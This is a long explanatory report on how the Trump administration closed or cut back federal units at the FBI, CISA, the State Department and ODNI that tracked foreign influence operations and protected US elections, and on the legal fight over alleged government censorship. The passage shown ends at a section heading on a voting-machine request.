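# The Trump administration's dismantling of US foreign influence and election-security programs

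## How the federal programs worked, and the executive order on censorship

Between January and August 2025, the second Trump administration closed or cut back the main federal units that tracked foreign influence operations against the United States and helped states protect their elections. The units were in the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies. Most of the programs dated from Trump's first term. Administration officials said the units had censored Americans, duplicated other offices or become political. Former officials, many state election officials and outside researchers replied that the cuts exposed elections to Russia, China and Iran.

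### Influence and interference

This debate conflates two threats, foreign influence operations and election interference. James Lindsay distinguishes them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, written in October 2026 after an interview with Jessica Brandt, who ran ODNI's center on foreign influence during the 2024 campaign. A foreign influence operation is an effort by a foreign government or its agents to shape what voters, candidates or parties think or do. It may be open, like the broadcasts of Russia's RT, or covert, like fake social media accounts and illegal campaign money. Election interference is an effort to disrupt the running of the election itself, for example by phoning in bomb threats to polling places, locking up voting data with ransomware or altering voter rolls.

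Influence operations are old and common, while interference is much rarer. It is very hard to tell whether an influence operation has ever changed an election result, because so many other things influence how people vote. Official inquiries have mostly studied how these operations work and how widespread they are.

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024), congressional investigators found that Russia's 2016 operation included attacks on state voter registration databases, hacks of organizations and social media campaigns. US intelligence agencies had already judged in January 2017 that the operation was a marked escalation over earlier ones. At the time of the operation, no federal office was responsible for combining information about these activities and warning the targets.

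### Who did what

The government filled that gap piecemeal, which is part of why the later complaint about duplication had some surface plausibility. These were the main units:

- The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, formed in 2017, oversaw investigations of foreign influence operations across the bureau's 56 field offices and shared warnings about them. It looked only at Russia until after the 2018 midterms, when the FBI added China, Iran and other adversaries. Elections were a small part of its workload.
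- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps protect election systems. Trump signed the law creating it in 2018, as NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump* recounts. It also housed a small team on foreign influence, which dated from May 2018.
- The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which CISA funded, circulated threat warnings among election offices.
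- The election threats executive, a post ODNI created in 2019, leads the spy agencies' joint work on threats to US elections.
- ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center combined the agencies' intelligence on foreign influence and issued public warnings. Congress established it in December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), but it opened only in September 2022, under Biden.
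- The State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC) worked against foreign propaganda abroad. It dated from 2016, under Obama. Congress ended its funding in late 2024, and a smaller office known as R/FIMI replaced it that December.

The spy agencies collect intelligence overseas. ODNI's *Election Security* explains that the office dealt with state and local election officials through Homeland Security and the FBI. A warning might start with an intercept abroad, pass through analysts at ODNI, and reach a county through CISA or an FBI field office.

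A second route, to the social media companies, caused most of the trouble. The inspector general described it as a loop in which the FBI received intelligence about a foreign actor from another agency and passed it to a company, which could then look into the accounts on its platform. If the Justice Department obtained a court order, the company gave the FBI what it had found, which could produce new leads to share. By 2018, a Justice Department official, Adam Hickey, was calling this sharing a key component of the work against covert influence, VOA reported.

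FBI officials told the inspector general that their approach was "actor-driven", meaning that they started from who was behind an account and let the company decide whether the account broke its rules. But the inspector general's review of documents showed that the FBI also told companies about themes and narratives when it had intelligence that a foreign actor planned to push them. Neither the FBI nor the department had a specific policy for these exchanges until February 2024, although the exchanges had been going on for years.

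### The Pennsylvania ballot video

A case from the last weeks of the 2024 campaign shows how the programs divided the work. On the afternoon of October 24, a video spread on social media that seemed to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening mail ballots, cursing as he tore up those marked for Trump and leaving those for Kamala Harris intact. It drew hundreds of thousands of views on X alone.

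The county reacted first, and its election officials called the video a fake within three hours, AP reported. The envelopes were the wrong color, which made the fake easy to spot, and the officials referred the matter to law enforcement the same day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The county's Republican Party also called the video fake.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub traced the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that stages videos and hides their origin by spreading them through influencers and sham news sites. Linvill recognized the account that had posted the video because earlier Storm-1516 stories had started there, according to Michigan Public's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024). WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* reports that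 outside researchers linked the video to Russia before any federal agency publicly did so.

The federal government was the last to respond, on Friday night, a little over a day after the video began to spread widely. In a joint statement (ODNI, 2024), ODNI, the FBI and CISA attributed the video to Russian actors, based on intelligence and the earlier record of Russian operations. They warned that more such material would follow before and after election day. On November 1, the same agencies attributed to Russia a second video, which purported to show Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia.

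Others exposed the Pennsylvania fake and were the first to name its makers. Federal agencies added an official attribution, backed by intelligence that a university lab does not have, which newspapers and local officials of either party could cite. The value of that attribution is debatable. The county could debunk the fake alone because its staff were quick and the envelopes contained an obvious error, but it could not establish that Moscow was responsible, and a better forgery would have been harder to debunk.

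The video also shows why influence and interference are hard to separate in practice. It affected no real ballots, so it was an influence operation, but its purpose was to make people believe that somebody had rigged the count. Anyone rebutting it had to speak publicly about whether an American election was honest, which by 2024 was a partisan subject.

### The censorship complaint

In 2020, CISA ran a web page called Rumor Control that corrected false claims about voting, including some of Trump's claims about fraud. Trump fired the agency's director, Christopher Krebs, partly over those corrections. Republicans later argued that CISA had gone beyond its job and infringed on conservative speech, which its leaders denied.

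The more serious charge concerned what officials said to companies in private. In a practice it called switchboarding, CISA received reports, mostly from state and local officials, of false election information and forwarded them to the platforms. CISA's 2020 page *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force* dates the practice to 2018, when the reports concerned the time, place and manner of voting. The page defines misinformation as false but not meant to harm, disinformation as deliberately false, and malinformation as "based on fact, but used out of context" to mislead or harm. The last category includes true statements, and the page names domestic extremist groups alongside foreign actors as users of such material. Both points gave readers reason to worry about government policing of lawful speech.

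Missouri and Louisiana sued the Biden administration in May 2022, and five individuals joined the suit that August. They alleged that officials across the government had pressed social media platforms to remove or demote lawful posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and a news report on Hunter Biden's laptop. The case was first called *Missouri v. Biden* and later *Murthy v. Missouri*, after Surgeon General Vivek Murthy.

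The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) summarized the evidence, which was uneven. The harshest messages came from the White House and concerned vaccines. One official, annoyed that Facebook had left a post up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." The FBI and CISA met with platforms about elections before the 2020 and 2022 votes. Shortly before the 2020 election, the FBI warned of a possible Russian hack-and-leak operation, and some companies then changed their rules on hacked material. Several platforms suppressed the Hunter Biden laptop story because they believed it was such an operation. When CISA forwarded reports to platforms, it typically added that it would neither reward nor punish a company for how it handled them.

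In July 2023, Judge Terry Doughty in Louisiana found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment and barred several agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals narrowed the order but kept much of it. It found that the White House and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms, while CISA had "significantly encouraged" them without coercion.

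On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To win an order about future conduct, a plaintiff had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon censor them because of a particular government defendant, and that the order would help. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that none had shown this. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had often started before officials contacted them. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for Twitter's restrictions on election-related content, but his own declaration showed that Twitter had applied its rule against posting private, intimate media without consent.

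Barrett wrote that the Court was not reaching the merits, so *Murthy* is not a finding that censorship did or did not happen. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, would have decided the question and thought that the White House had coerced Facebook, according to Howe in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation*. His argument also concerned COVID-19 and the White House rather than the election work of the FBI and CISA.

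The case went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs gather more evidence on standing. The court paused that process in February 2025, after the change of administration, and it never resumed. McFarland (2026) reported in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* that the parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026, and that the litigation ended two days later.

The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana is narrow. For ten years, it bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from dictating their moderation decisions. The ban covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. It does not bind the FBI, which the Fifth Circuit had judged more harshly than CISA. Officials may still give companies information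 to use as they wish and say that a post is wrong. The parties agreed that the settlement is not an admission about the facts.

Missouri Attorney General Catherine Hanaway nevertheless announced the end of the "biggest violation of the First Amendment in our nation's history" in *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*. In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, DiResta (2026) objects that by 2026 the government no longer wanted to win, so a settlement between two parties who agreed proves little. DiResta is hardly neutral, having been accused of censorship over earlier research at Stanford, but the decree's text supports the objection.

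DiResta makes the same objection to a second settlement, reached in April 2026, of a suit that two conservative outlets and Texas brought against the State Department. The plaintiffs accused the GEC of supporting firms that, in separate work, had rated the outlets unreliable. No court ruled on the merits in that case either.

### Executive Order 14149

Trump signed the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term and less than seven months after the Supreme Court had left the question open. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025), is about a page long and has four sections.

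In Section 1, Trump answers the question the Court had not answered. He declares that over the previous four years the government "trampled free speech rights by censoring Americans' speech on online platforms," often through "substantial coercive pressure" on companies, under the guise of fighting misinformation, disinformation and malinformation. The section cites no case, document or incident. Its four-year period also leaves out the FBI's hack-and-leak warning and the suppression of the laptop story, both of which happened during the 2020 campaign, while Trump was president.

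Section 2 sets out four policies. The government is to secure the right to constitutionally protected speech. No federal officer, employee or agent may engage in or facilitate conduct that "would unconstitutionally abridge the free speech of any American citizen," and no taxpayer resources may go to such conduct. The government is also to identify past misconduct related to censorship and take "appropriate action" to correct it.

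Section 3(a) prohibits departments, agencies and employees from acting or using federal resources in ways contrary to those policies. Section 3(b) requires the Attorney General, in consultation with other agency heads, to investigate federal activities of the previous four years that were inconsistent with the order, and to send the President a report recommending remedies.

Under Section 4, which is mostly standard language, the order leaves intact the authority that Congress has given any agency, applies only as far as existing law allows, and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

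The order's ban changes the law very little, because it covers only what is done "unconstitutionally," which the First Amendment already forbade. If the FBI tells a platform that Russian intelligence runs a certain account, it violates the order only by violating the First Amendment. The inspector general had seen no apparent First Amendment problem in simply sharing such information. The risk arose when officials shared it in a way that a company could reasonably take as coercion or strong encouragement to suppress speech. A public statement like the one on the Bucks County video, which asked no platform to remove anything, is even less likely to violate the First Amendment.

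The order does not name any office for closure, and it does not mention CISA, the FBI's task force, or the work of the State Department or ODNI. The closures came later, through separate decisions in each department. The order gave the officials who made those decisions a presidential finding that work against "disinformation" had been a cover for censorship, and a loosely worded instruction to correct it.

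The inquiry could have supplied the missing evidence. Section 3(b) sets no deadline and does not require publication, so the White House may have a report, but none appears to have become public by early December 2026. The *Murthy* settlement, signed fourteen months after the order, repeats Trump's findings and the instruction to investigate but cites no results. The Justice Department has published comparable work on other subjects. In April 2026, under a different order, it released a report on alleged bias against Christians, which it announced in *Task Force Publishes Report on Eradicating Anti-Christian Bias and Restoring Religious Liberty*. That November, Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) praised another report on the Senate floor, about the Biden Justice Department's treatment of protesting parents (*Grassley Speaks on Recent DOJ Report*).

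## The units closed or reduced at the FBI, the State Department and ODNI

### The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force

The first closure came on February 5, 2025, sixteen days after Trump signed the censorship order. Pam Bondi issued 14 policy memos that day, her first as attorney general. On the fourth page of one of them, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), she disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The rest of the memo is mostly about how prosecutors should choose charges and which crimes they should prioritize, starting with immigration offenses, human trafficking and drug cartels.

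The task force then had around 50 agents and support staff in three squads, according to NBC Connecticut's *Bondi ends FBI effort to combat foreign influence in US politics* (2025). After Judge Doughty ruled against the government in 2023, the task force stopped briefing social media companies on foreign campaigns, but it resumed the following year.

Bondi said she was closing the task force to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and to end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion." CyberScoop's *DOJ disbands foreign influence task force, limits scope of FARA prosecutions* (2025) points out that she offered no further rationale, and a department spokesperson told NBC that the order spoke for itself. Bondi did not mention censorship, and her memo cites Trump's separate order on the "weaponization" of government, not Executive Order 14149. Her second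 reason is an odd fit for the task force, because prosecutors, not FBI agents, decide whom to charge. It makes more sense as a reason for limiting FARA prosecutions, the other change she made in the same paragraph.

That change concerned the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register and disclose that work. The work can be legal, but hiding it is an offense, so prosecutors could use FARA against covert influence without proving that anyone had stolen a secret. Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA, and under a related statute on agents of foreign governments, to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors." She told the department's FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance.

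Civil enforcement was weak. *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities*, by Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Skadden, explained that under existing law the department could only ask a court for an injunction, and that civil fines would need new legislation. Someone who secretly lobbied for a foreign state, without doing anything resembling espionage, therefore risked little more than a court order to comply.

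In 2024, prosecutors and FBI agents exposed an alleged scheme in which Russian-backed media funneled $10 million to a conservative US media company that hired prominent right-wing influencers. Prosecutors would have trouble bringing a similar case under FARA while the memo applies, because secretly paying for commentary does not much resemble traditional espionage.

Frank Figliuzzi, who once ran FBI counterintelligence, told NBC that the order was "astounding" and had created "a free for all for foreign intel services seeking influence." David Laufman, who headed the Justice Department's counterintelligence section under Obama, questioned whether Bondi was committed to fighting covert foreign influence at all. Andrew Bakaj, a former intelligence officer who represented the whistleblower in the 2019 Ukraine affair, called the closure an open invitation to foreign powers to help Trump and his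 allies win elections.

Republicans also had grievances about FARA. It had figured in the cases against two of Trump's associates, Michael Flynn and Paul Manafort, both of whom he later pardoned. Bob Livingston, a former Republican congressman, had just described in *The Wall Street Journal* an agonizing FARA investigation that ended without charges, while Hunter Biden never faced FARA charges over his foreign work. But the Biden Justice Department also prosecuted Democrats over foreign ties, including Senator Robert Menendez, whom a jury convicted, which weakens the claim that such prosecutions were politically motivated. Some nonpartisan observers also worried about prosecutors' discretion. Hong and colleagues observed that the department had in recent years stretched FARA to cover sovereign wealth funds and business figures with ties to presidential administrations.

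Bondi named no successor to the task force, and an FBI official told NBC that its staff were looking for other assignments. The memo does not stop the FBI's field offices from investigating foreign agents, and Bondi listed "hostile nation states" among the country's historic threats. But the bureau lost the team that oversaw those investigations nationally and passed warnings to companies and election officials.

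### The State Department's Global Engagement Center and R/FIMI

The State Department's unit closed twice, first under Biden and then under Trump. It began in 2016 as the Global Engagement Center, set up to counter terrorist messaging. That December, Congress extended its mandate to foreign governments' propaganda, and in 2018 told it to lead the federal government's work on the subject. The center had a budget of $61 million and more than 120 staff, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*.

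The State Department's Global Engagement Center published reports on Russian propaganda networks and paid outside groups to identify foreign campaigns. ASIS International (2025), citing Politico, credits it with exposing a major disinformation campaign in Africa and putting together an international agreement backed by about two dozen countries. It was less successful at leading other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Termination of the State Department's Global Engagement Center* (2024), the department's inspector general found in 2022 that the center relied too heavily on contractors and played a supporting role to better-funded efforts elsewhere, but still judged it "generally effective" at supporting other agencies' programs.

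The center's legal authority lapsed on December 23, 2024, after Congress failed to extend it. Some members had proposed extending it through fiscal 2031 and adding a ban on grants to groups that would engage in partisan activity or unconstitutional censorship, but Congress left the proposal out of that year's defense bill. A December 17 spending bill included a one-year extension, but the House took no further action on that bill, and the one Congress passed four days later did not include an extension.

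The State Department then moved staff and work into a new office, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, or R/FIMI. The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025), which represented two conservative outlets suing the department, accused the Biden administration of having "sidestepped" Congress's decision. The complaint has some merit, because Congress had considered several extensions and passed none. But Congress had not forbidden the work, and the Congressional Research Service expected it to continue elsewhere in the department.

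Rubio closed R/FIMI on April 16, 2025. The Independent's *Trump admin closes State Department office battling foreign disinformation* reports that the department had fired about 80 of the office's contractors the month before and cut nearly all its contracts, and that it put the remaining 40 employees on paid leave that morning. The total of about 120 people is close to the size of the GEC's staff, which suggests that R/FIMI was largely the GEC under a new name.

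Rubio said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and had "spent millions of dollars to actively silence and censor the voices of Americans." Reuters noted that his statement gave no details of how it had done so. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025), Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called the GEC "an un-American assault on free speech."

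James Rubin, who led the GEC until December 2024, had maintained that its mission was exclusively foreign, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US shuts down office combating Russian disinformation, Rubio says*. Ned Price, a former department spokesman, called Rubio's account "deeply misleading," according to FOX 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran*. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said Trump was ceding the global information space to America's adversaries, referring also to his dismantling of Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster.

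### The censorship charge against the GEC

The charge mostly concerns two organizations that the GEC supported, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). Both rate news sites for reliability and had rated The Daily Wire and The Federalist as unreliable. In December 2023, the two outlets and Texas sued the State Department. They argued that advertisers relied on such ratings, and that the government had therefore helped fund technology that could "render disfavored press outlets unprofitable."

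DiResta traced what the support paid for. NewsGuard declared that none of its State Department money had funded its ratings of American publications. The plaintiffs replied that this did not matter because the GEC had promoted the company, including by listing it in Disinfo Cloud, an online directory of tools. GDI had won $100,000 in a 2021 technology contest that the GEC funded, and the plaintiffs argued that money for its infrastructure supported everything it did. That argument has some merit, since a grant for one project frees up money for others, but it would make the GEC responsible for ratings that it neither commissioned nor directly paid for.

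The consent decree that settled the suit in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas contains better evidence for the plaintiffs. In it, the department promises to request the removal of some media literacy videos it funded. According to the decree, the videos "specifically labeled Media Plaintiffs unreliable" and recommended tools that would limit or filter their speech. The government had little reason by then to dispute the plaintiffs' descriptions, but if this one is accurate, the department paid for training that steered people away from American news outlets, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusively foreign mission. It is unclear from the decree whether the GEC or another part of the department provided the money.

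The GEC was also careless at times. The Next Move's *America's Information War Self-Own* describes sloppy lists of suspect accounts, which damaged confidence in the center's work. The platforms acted only against listed accounts that they themselves found to be fake or in breach of their rules.

Rubio's own later evidence was weaker. Alder reported for FedScoop that Rubio wrote a blog post quoting a book in which Richard Stengel, a former official associated with the GEC, compared Trump's techniques to Russian disinformation. That comparison does not show that the center suppressed anyone's speech. The center had said it took steps to exclude Americans' data from its searches.

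In the *Murthy* litigation, the Fifth Circuit dropped the State Department from the injunction for lack of evidence. In the Daily Wire case, the Texas court refused to dismiss the suit and let the plaintiffs gather evidence, so it thought the claims plausible enough to proceed, but never ruled on whether they were true. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden State Department's Alleged Social Media Censorship* nevertheless quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, describing the April 2026 settlement as "righting the historic wrong."

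Until January 31, 2036, the decree bars the department from funding or promoting tools intended to suppress, demote or fact-check the protected speech of Americans or domestic news outlets. The department must also confirm its compliance in a yearly letter to the two outlets. It may still use such tools internally against foreign threats, and work with foreign governments and private groups to counter them. The decree would therefore allow much of what the GEC did abroad. On the public evidence, the complaints justified tighter grant rules, like those Congress considered in 2024, more clearly than they justified closing the office.

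Some of the GEC's arrangements outlasted the April 2025 closure. The department announced that September that it was dismantling them, according to New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Prompted by NCLA's Suit, State Dep't Comes Clean and Ends Scheme* (2025). Some of the work returned in another form about a year after Rubio closed R/FIMI, when he sent a cable telling embassies to counter hostile messaging and expose adversaries' behavior, with help from local influencers and the Pentagon's psychological operations unit.

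In *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, Tom Uren (2026) doubted that this would work. Uren, who had dealt with the GEC and thought it rightly focused on foreign interference, pointed out that each embassy would now face well-funded campaigns alone. The cable recommended Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts. Uren objected that the feature checks individual claims and does little to uncover the network behind them.

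The GEC worked abroad, so its closure affected American elections less directly than the loss of the FBI team did. The ODNI unit dealt directly with those elections.

### ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center

The center combined the spy agencies' intelligence and also ran the process for deciding when to warn the public, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). When signs of foreign interference appeared, the center convened a panel from the intelligence agencies to evaluate them. The panel could pass its assessment to senior officials from several departments, who considered whether to recommend a public warning. If they recommended one, the Director of National Intelligence convened cabinet secretaries and agency heads, or their deputies, to decide what to publish and when. Otherwise, the FBI could still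 notify the organizations concerned.

On August 20, 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0. ODNI said in a fact sheet that she was "refocusing" the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moving its core functions to two other parts of the office, Mission Integration and the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* cites an official who said the center would lose 19 staff members. ODNI expected the change to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the $700 million it expected to save through the whole reorganization.

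ODNI gave inconsistent figures for its overall staff cut. In its press release, ODNI (2025) promised a reduction of over 40% by the end of September, but in its fact sheet it put the reduction at nearly 50%. Officials told Axios that ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and would have about 1,300 after the reorganization. By those numbers, the total cut is roughly 35%, and staff had fallen by about 25% before the announcement, compared with nearly 30% in the fact sheet.

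Different ways of counting may explain the gap. The cuts included leaving vacant posts unfilled and sending staff on loan back to their home agencies, so a percentage of all posts would differ from a percentage of people at work. ODNI did not say what its percentages measured, so the headcounts are safer to rely on.

Gabbard's first argument against the center was that it was redundant. The fact sheet says that the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, another part of ODNI, already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans.

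A month earlier, the Senate Intelligence Committee had also approved a bill that would have closed the center, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The committee voted 15–2, with most Democrats in favor, but the bill also covered many other matters.

The plan for the two remaining offices weakens the argument. Overlap does not show that another office was doing the center's job of combining everything the government knew about foreign influence. The fact sheet also lists security clearances, counterintelligence threats and leaks as the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's priorities, but not foreign influence.

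Gabbard also argued that the previous administration had used the center and its predecessors to justify suppressing speech. Her main example is that the election threats executive, whose office the fact sheet treats as a predecessor of the center, coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google shortly before Twitter suppressed the Hunter Biden laptop story in October 2020. Trump was president then, and the center did not open until 2022. The fact sheet is more tentative about the center itself, alleging a relationship with social media companies that "may have been used" against Americans, and it includes no documents.

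The center's record in 2024 also counts against the charge of partisanship. Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, which criticizes the reorganization, notes that the center published regular updates on Russia, China and Iran, and went to great lengths to explain that Iran wanted to undermine Trump's candidacy. An office working to protect Democrats would have had little reason to do that. Just Security adds that the center never recommended censoring particular sources. But the center's legal remit included open and covert foreign efforts to shape "public opinion within the United States," so there was some basis for concern about its effect on domestic debate.

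The fact sheet also disputes the intelligence agencies' finding that Putin had wanted to help Trump in 2016, calling it "manufactured." *Gabbard announces 40% cut to workforce at key U.S. intelligence office* (Tucker and Madhani, 2025) describes the reorganization as part of a wider effort to rethink how the government assesses foreign threats to elections. Gabbard had recently released documents meant to discredit the finding about 2016, and she revoked the security clearances of 37 current and former officials the same week she announced the cuts.

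### The center's legal status

Just Security wrote that the center could not formally close until 2028. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* provides for the center within ODNI and allows the director to terminate it only after December 31, 2028. The director must first show Congress that other intelligence offices can and will perform its functions. The center does not expire automatically.

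Gabbard did not announce the center's termination. The law requires the center to have analysts from every intelligence agency and a head who reports directly to the Director of National Intelligence, and it requires a report to Congress at least once a year. A center that survives only as functions spread across other offices may not meet those requirements. But the law sets no minimum budget or staff, so the center could legally continue to exist without enough of either to do its work.

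The Senate committee's 2025 bill would have removed the obstacle by requiring a plan within 90 days to close the center, followed by a gradual shutdown. Congress left that provision out of the final law. The contents of U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) include a section ending another ODNI unit, the Office of Engagement, but none ending the center. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the following year's bill, which again omits the center from its list of offices to abolish.

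## CISA's withdrawal from election security and its partial return in 2026

CISA worked more closely with election officials than any other agency the administration cut. It gave them practical security help and countered false information about voting. The censorship charge concerned only the work on false information, but the administration cut both.

### What CISA did for election offices

CISA's practical help was free and voluntary. The agency scanned election systems for weaknesses, inspected polling places and offices, ran emergency exercises for officials, and helped them respond to attacks. In 2023 and 2024, it carried out over 700 cybersecurity assessments and nearly 1,300 physical ones, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told Congress in May 2024 that nearly 1,000 election offices and other election bodies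 were getting weekly scan reports, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2025). CISA also had election advisers in its ten regions and funded the EI-ISAC.

The work on false information was much smaller. CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say* reports that it grew after the 2018 midterms and included a mock debate about pineapple on pizza, meant to show how foreign governments exploit online arguments. In 2022, as court challenges mounted, CISA scaled back its dealings with social media companies over disinformation. Brandon Wales, the agency's former executive director, told a House hearing in January 2025 that the disinformation work had cost less than $2 million when CISA last checked. That is less than 0.1 percent of the agency's roughly $3 billion budget.

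### The cuts of 2025

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began with 17 CISA employees who had worked on election security, putting them on paid leave in early February 2025. DHS spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said they had worked on foreign influence operations or on mis-, dis- and malinformation, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA staff focused on disinformation and influence operations put on leave*. One of CyberScoop's sources knew of only eight employees who did that work, so the leave may also have included staff with other election duties.

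A week later, on February 14, CISA's acting director, Bridget Bean, sent staff a memo pausing "all election security activities," according to the Brennan Center, a voting-rights group that opposed the cuts. Bean also ordered a review of every position and program that touched election security, going back to Trump's first term, and cut off money for the EI-ISAC. She said she wanted to make sure CISA "is focused exclusively on executing its cyber and physical security mission," CBS News reported. But the pause covered work that fits that mission, such as scanning voter registration systems for cybersecurity and inspecting the physical security of polling places.

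The review had two parts. In March, CISA (2025) told Representative Joseph Morelle that it had finished an initial review under Executive Order 14149, which focused particularly on mis-, dis- and malinformation. Votebeat (2025) reported that the rest of CISA's election work stayed on hold during what an agency official called a "broader internal assessment" of funding, products, activities and personnel. According to a letter from Senator Warner's office (2026), CISA said that it completed its review that month but indicated that it would not publish the report.

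Congress could not get a copy of the review either. Padilla and Morelle (2025), the senior Democrats on the two committees that oversee federal elections, asked for one in April 2025 and again in July. House Democrats were still asking in June 2026, when they wrote that CISA had never released the results. The review might have shown whether CISA had done anything improper and why scans and site visits had to stop while the review was under way, but outsiders have only the administration's word on both.

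The EI-ISAC permanently lost its federal funding. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs both the EI-ISAC, which all 50 states had joined by late 2018, and the larger Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments generally. In March 2025, CISA halted roughly $10 million a year in funding for the two centers, and it later ended its arrangement with the Multi-State ISAC. The agency said this would eliminate duplication and free money for more important work.

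DHS then ordered CISA employees to take jobs elsewhere in the department, including at its immigration agencies, often in distant cities. They had seven days to reply and could lose their jobs if they refused. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the first orders went to members of the election team, who were still on leave. A former official knew of nobody in the core group on leave over election disinformation who had avoided reassignment. CISA also eliminated its regional election adviser positions.

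More layoffs followed during the government shutdown that October. DHS justified them by saying CISA had been focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering." That does not explain the cuts well, because they hit a unit that helped protect chemical plants, as well as teams that worked with state governments and other partners.

By mid-2025, nearly 1,000 people had left CISA or been removed from active service, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* (2026). CBS called this nearly a third of the workforce, but its staffing totals, about 3,400 before and about 2,500 after, show a drop of just over a quarter. These figures cover the entire agency, which also protects federal networks, water systems and other infrastructure, so they do not support CBS's headline that Trump's team had cut "thousands of election-focused federal workers." The dedicated Election Security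 Program had 14 positions and a budget of about $39.6 million, according to Defense One (2025). Election offices also relied on CISA's general security staff, so the wider losses affected them too.

Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez found in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted as midterms near* that officials in a handful of states still got occasional assistance, sometimes by not mentioning that a security assessment was for elections. Election offices in large parts of the country got no election-specific support. In November 2025, for the first time in years, CISA did not open its election-day situation room, where officials around the country had shared news of threats.

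### The argument over CISA's mission

Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told senators at her confirmation hearing that CISA had strayed "far off mission." In Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), a CISA spokesman said that under Biden the agency had gone beyond its legal authority into "electioneering and censorship." He denied that CISA had stopped communicating with states and said it still gave election officials the threat intelligence and expertise they needed, but did not immediately say which services remained.

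Wales told the House that the disinformation work had not distracted CISA from its other missions, and he rejected the claim that it had censored Americans. The budget figures support him on distraction, but they don't show whether CISA censored anyone, since a program that costs little can still violate people's rights. Censorship would be a reason to close the disinformation team, but it would not explain why the agency stopped checking election offices for security flaws.

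Kim Wyman, a Republican who was Washington's secretary of state before leading CISA's election work under Biden, defended even the disinformation work. She told CyberScoop that large election offices would cope without it, but that small and medium-sized counties were already struggling. Geoff Hale, an election specialist whom CISA laid off, warned that the agency was withdrawing while the United States was at war with Iran, which had targeted several past elections.

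Republican state officials disagreed about federal help with election security. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, said in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled* that his state had benefited from CISA as "another set of eyes." Gabriel Sterling, Raffensperger's former chief operating officer, had long been skeptical of how CISA disclosed vulnerabilities but thought its early leaders at least knew what they were trying to do. "Now, I have no idea what the goal is," he told Votebeat. Missouri's Denny Hoskins, however, had "the utmost confidence" that the administration would help stop attacks. West Virginia's Kris Warner said his state had never depended on Washington to run its elections.

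Democrats were more critical. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, said the government had abandoned much of its commitment to helping states, including services it had provided in Trump's first term. But he did not think the states were back where they had been in 2016, because they had since built up their own defenses.

### The voting-machine request

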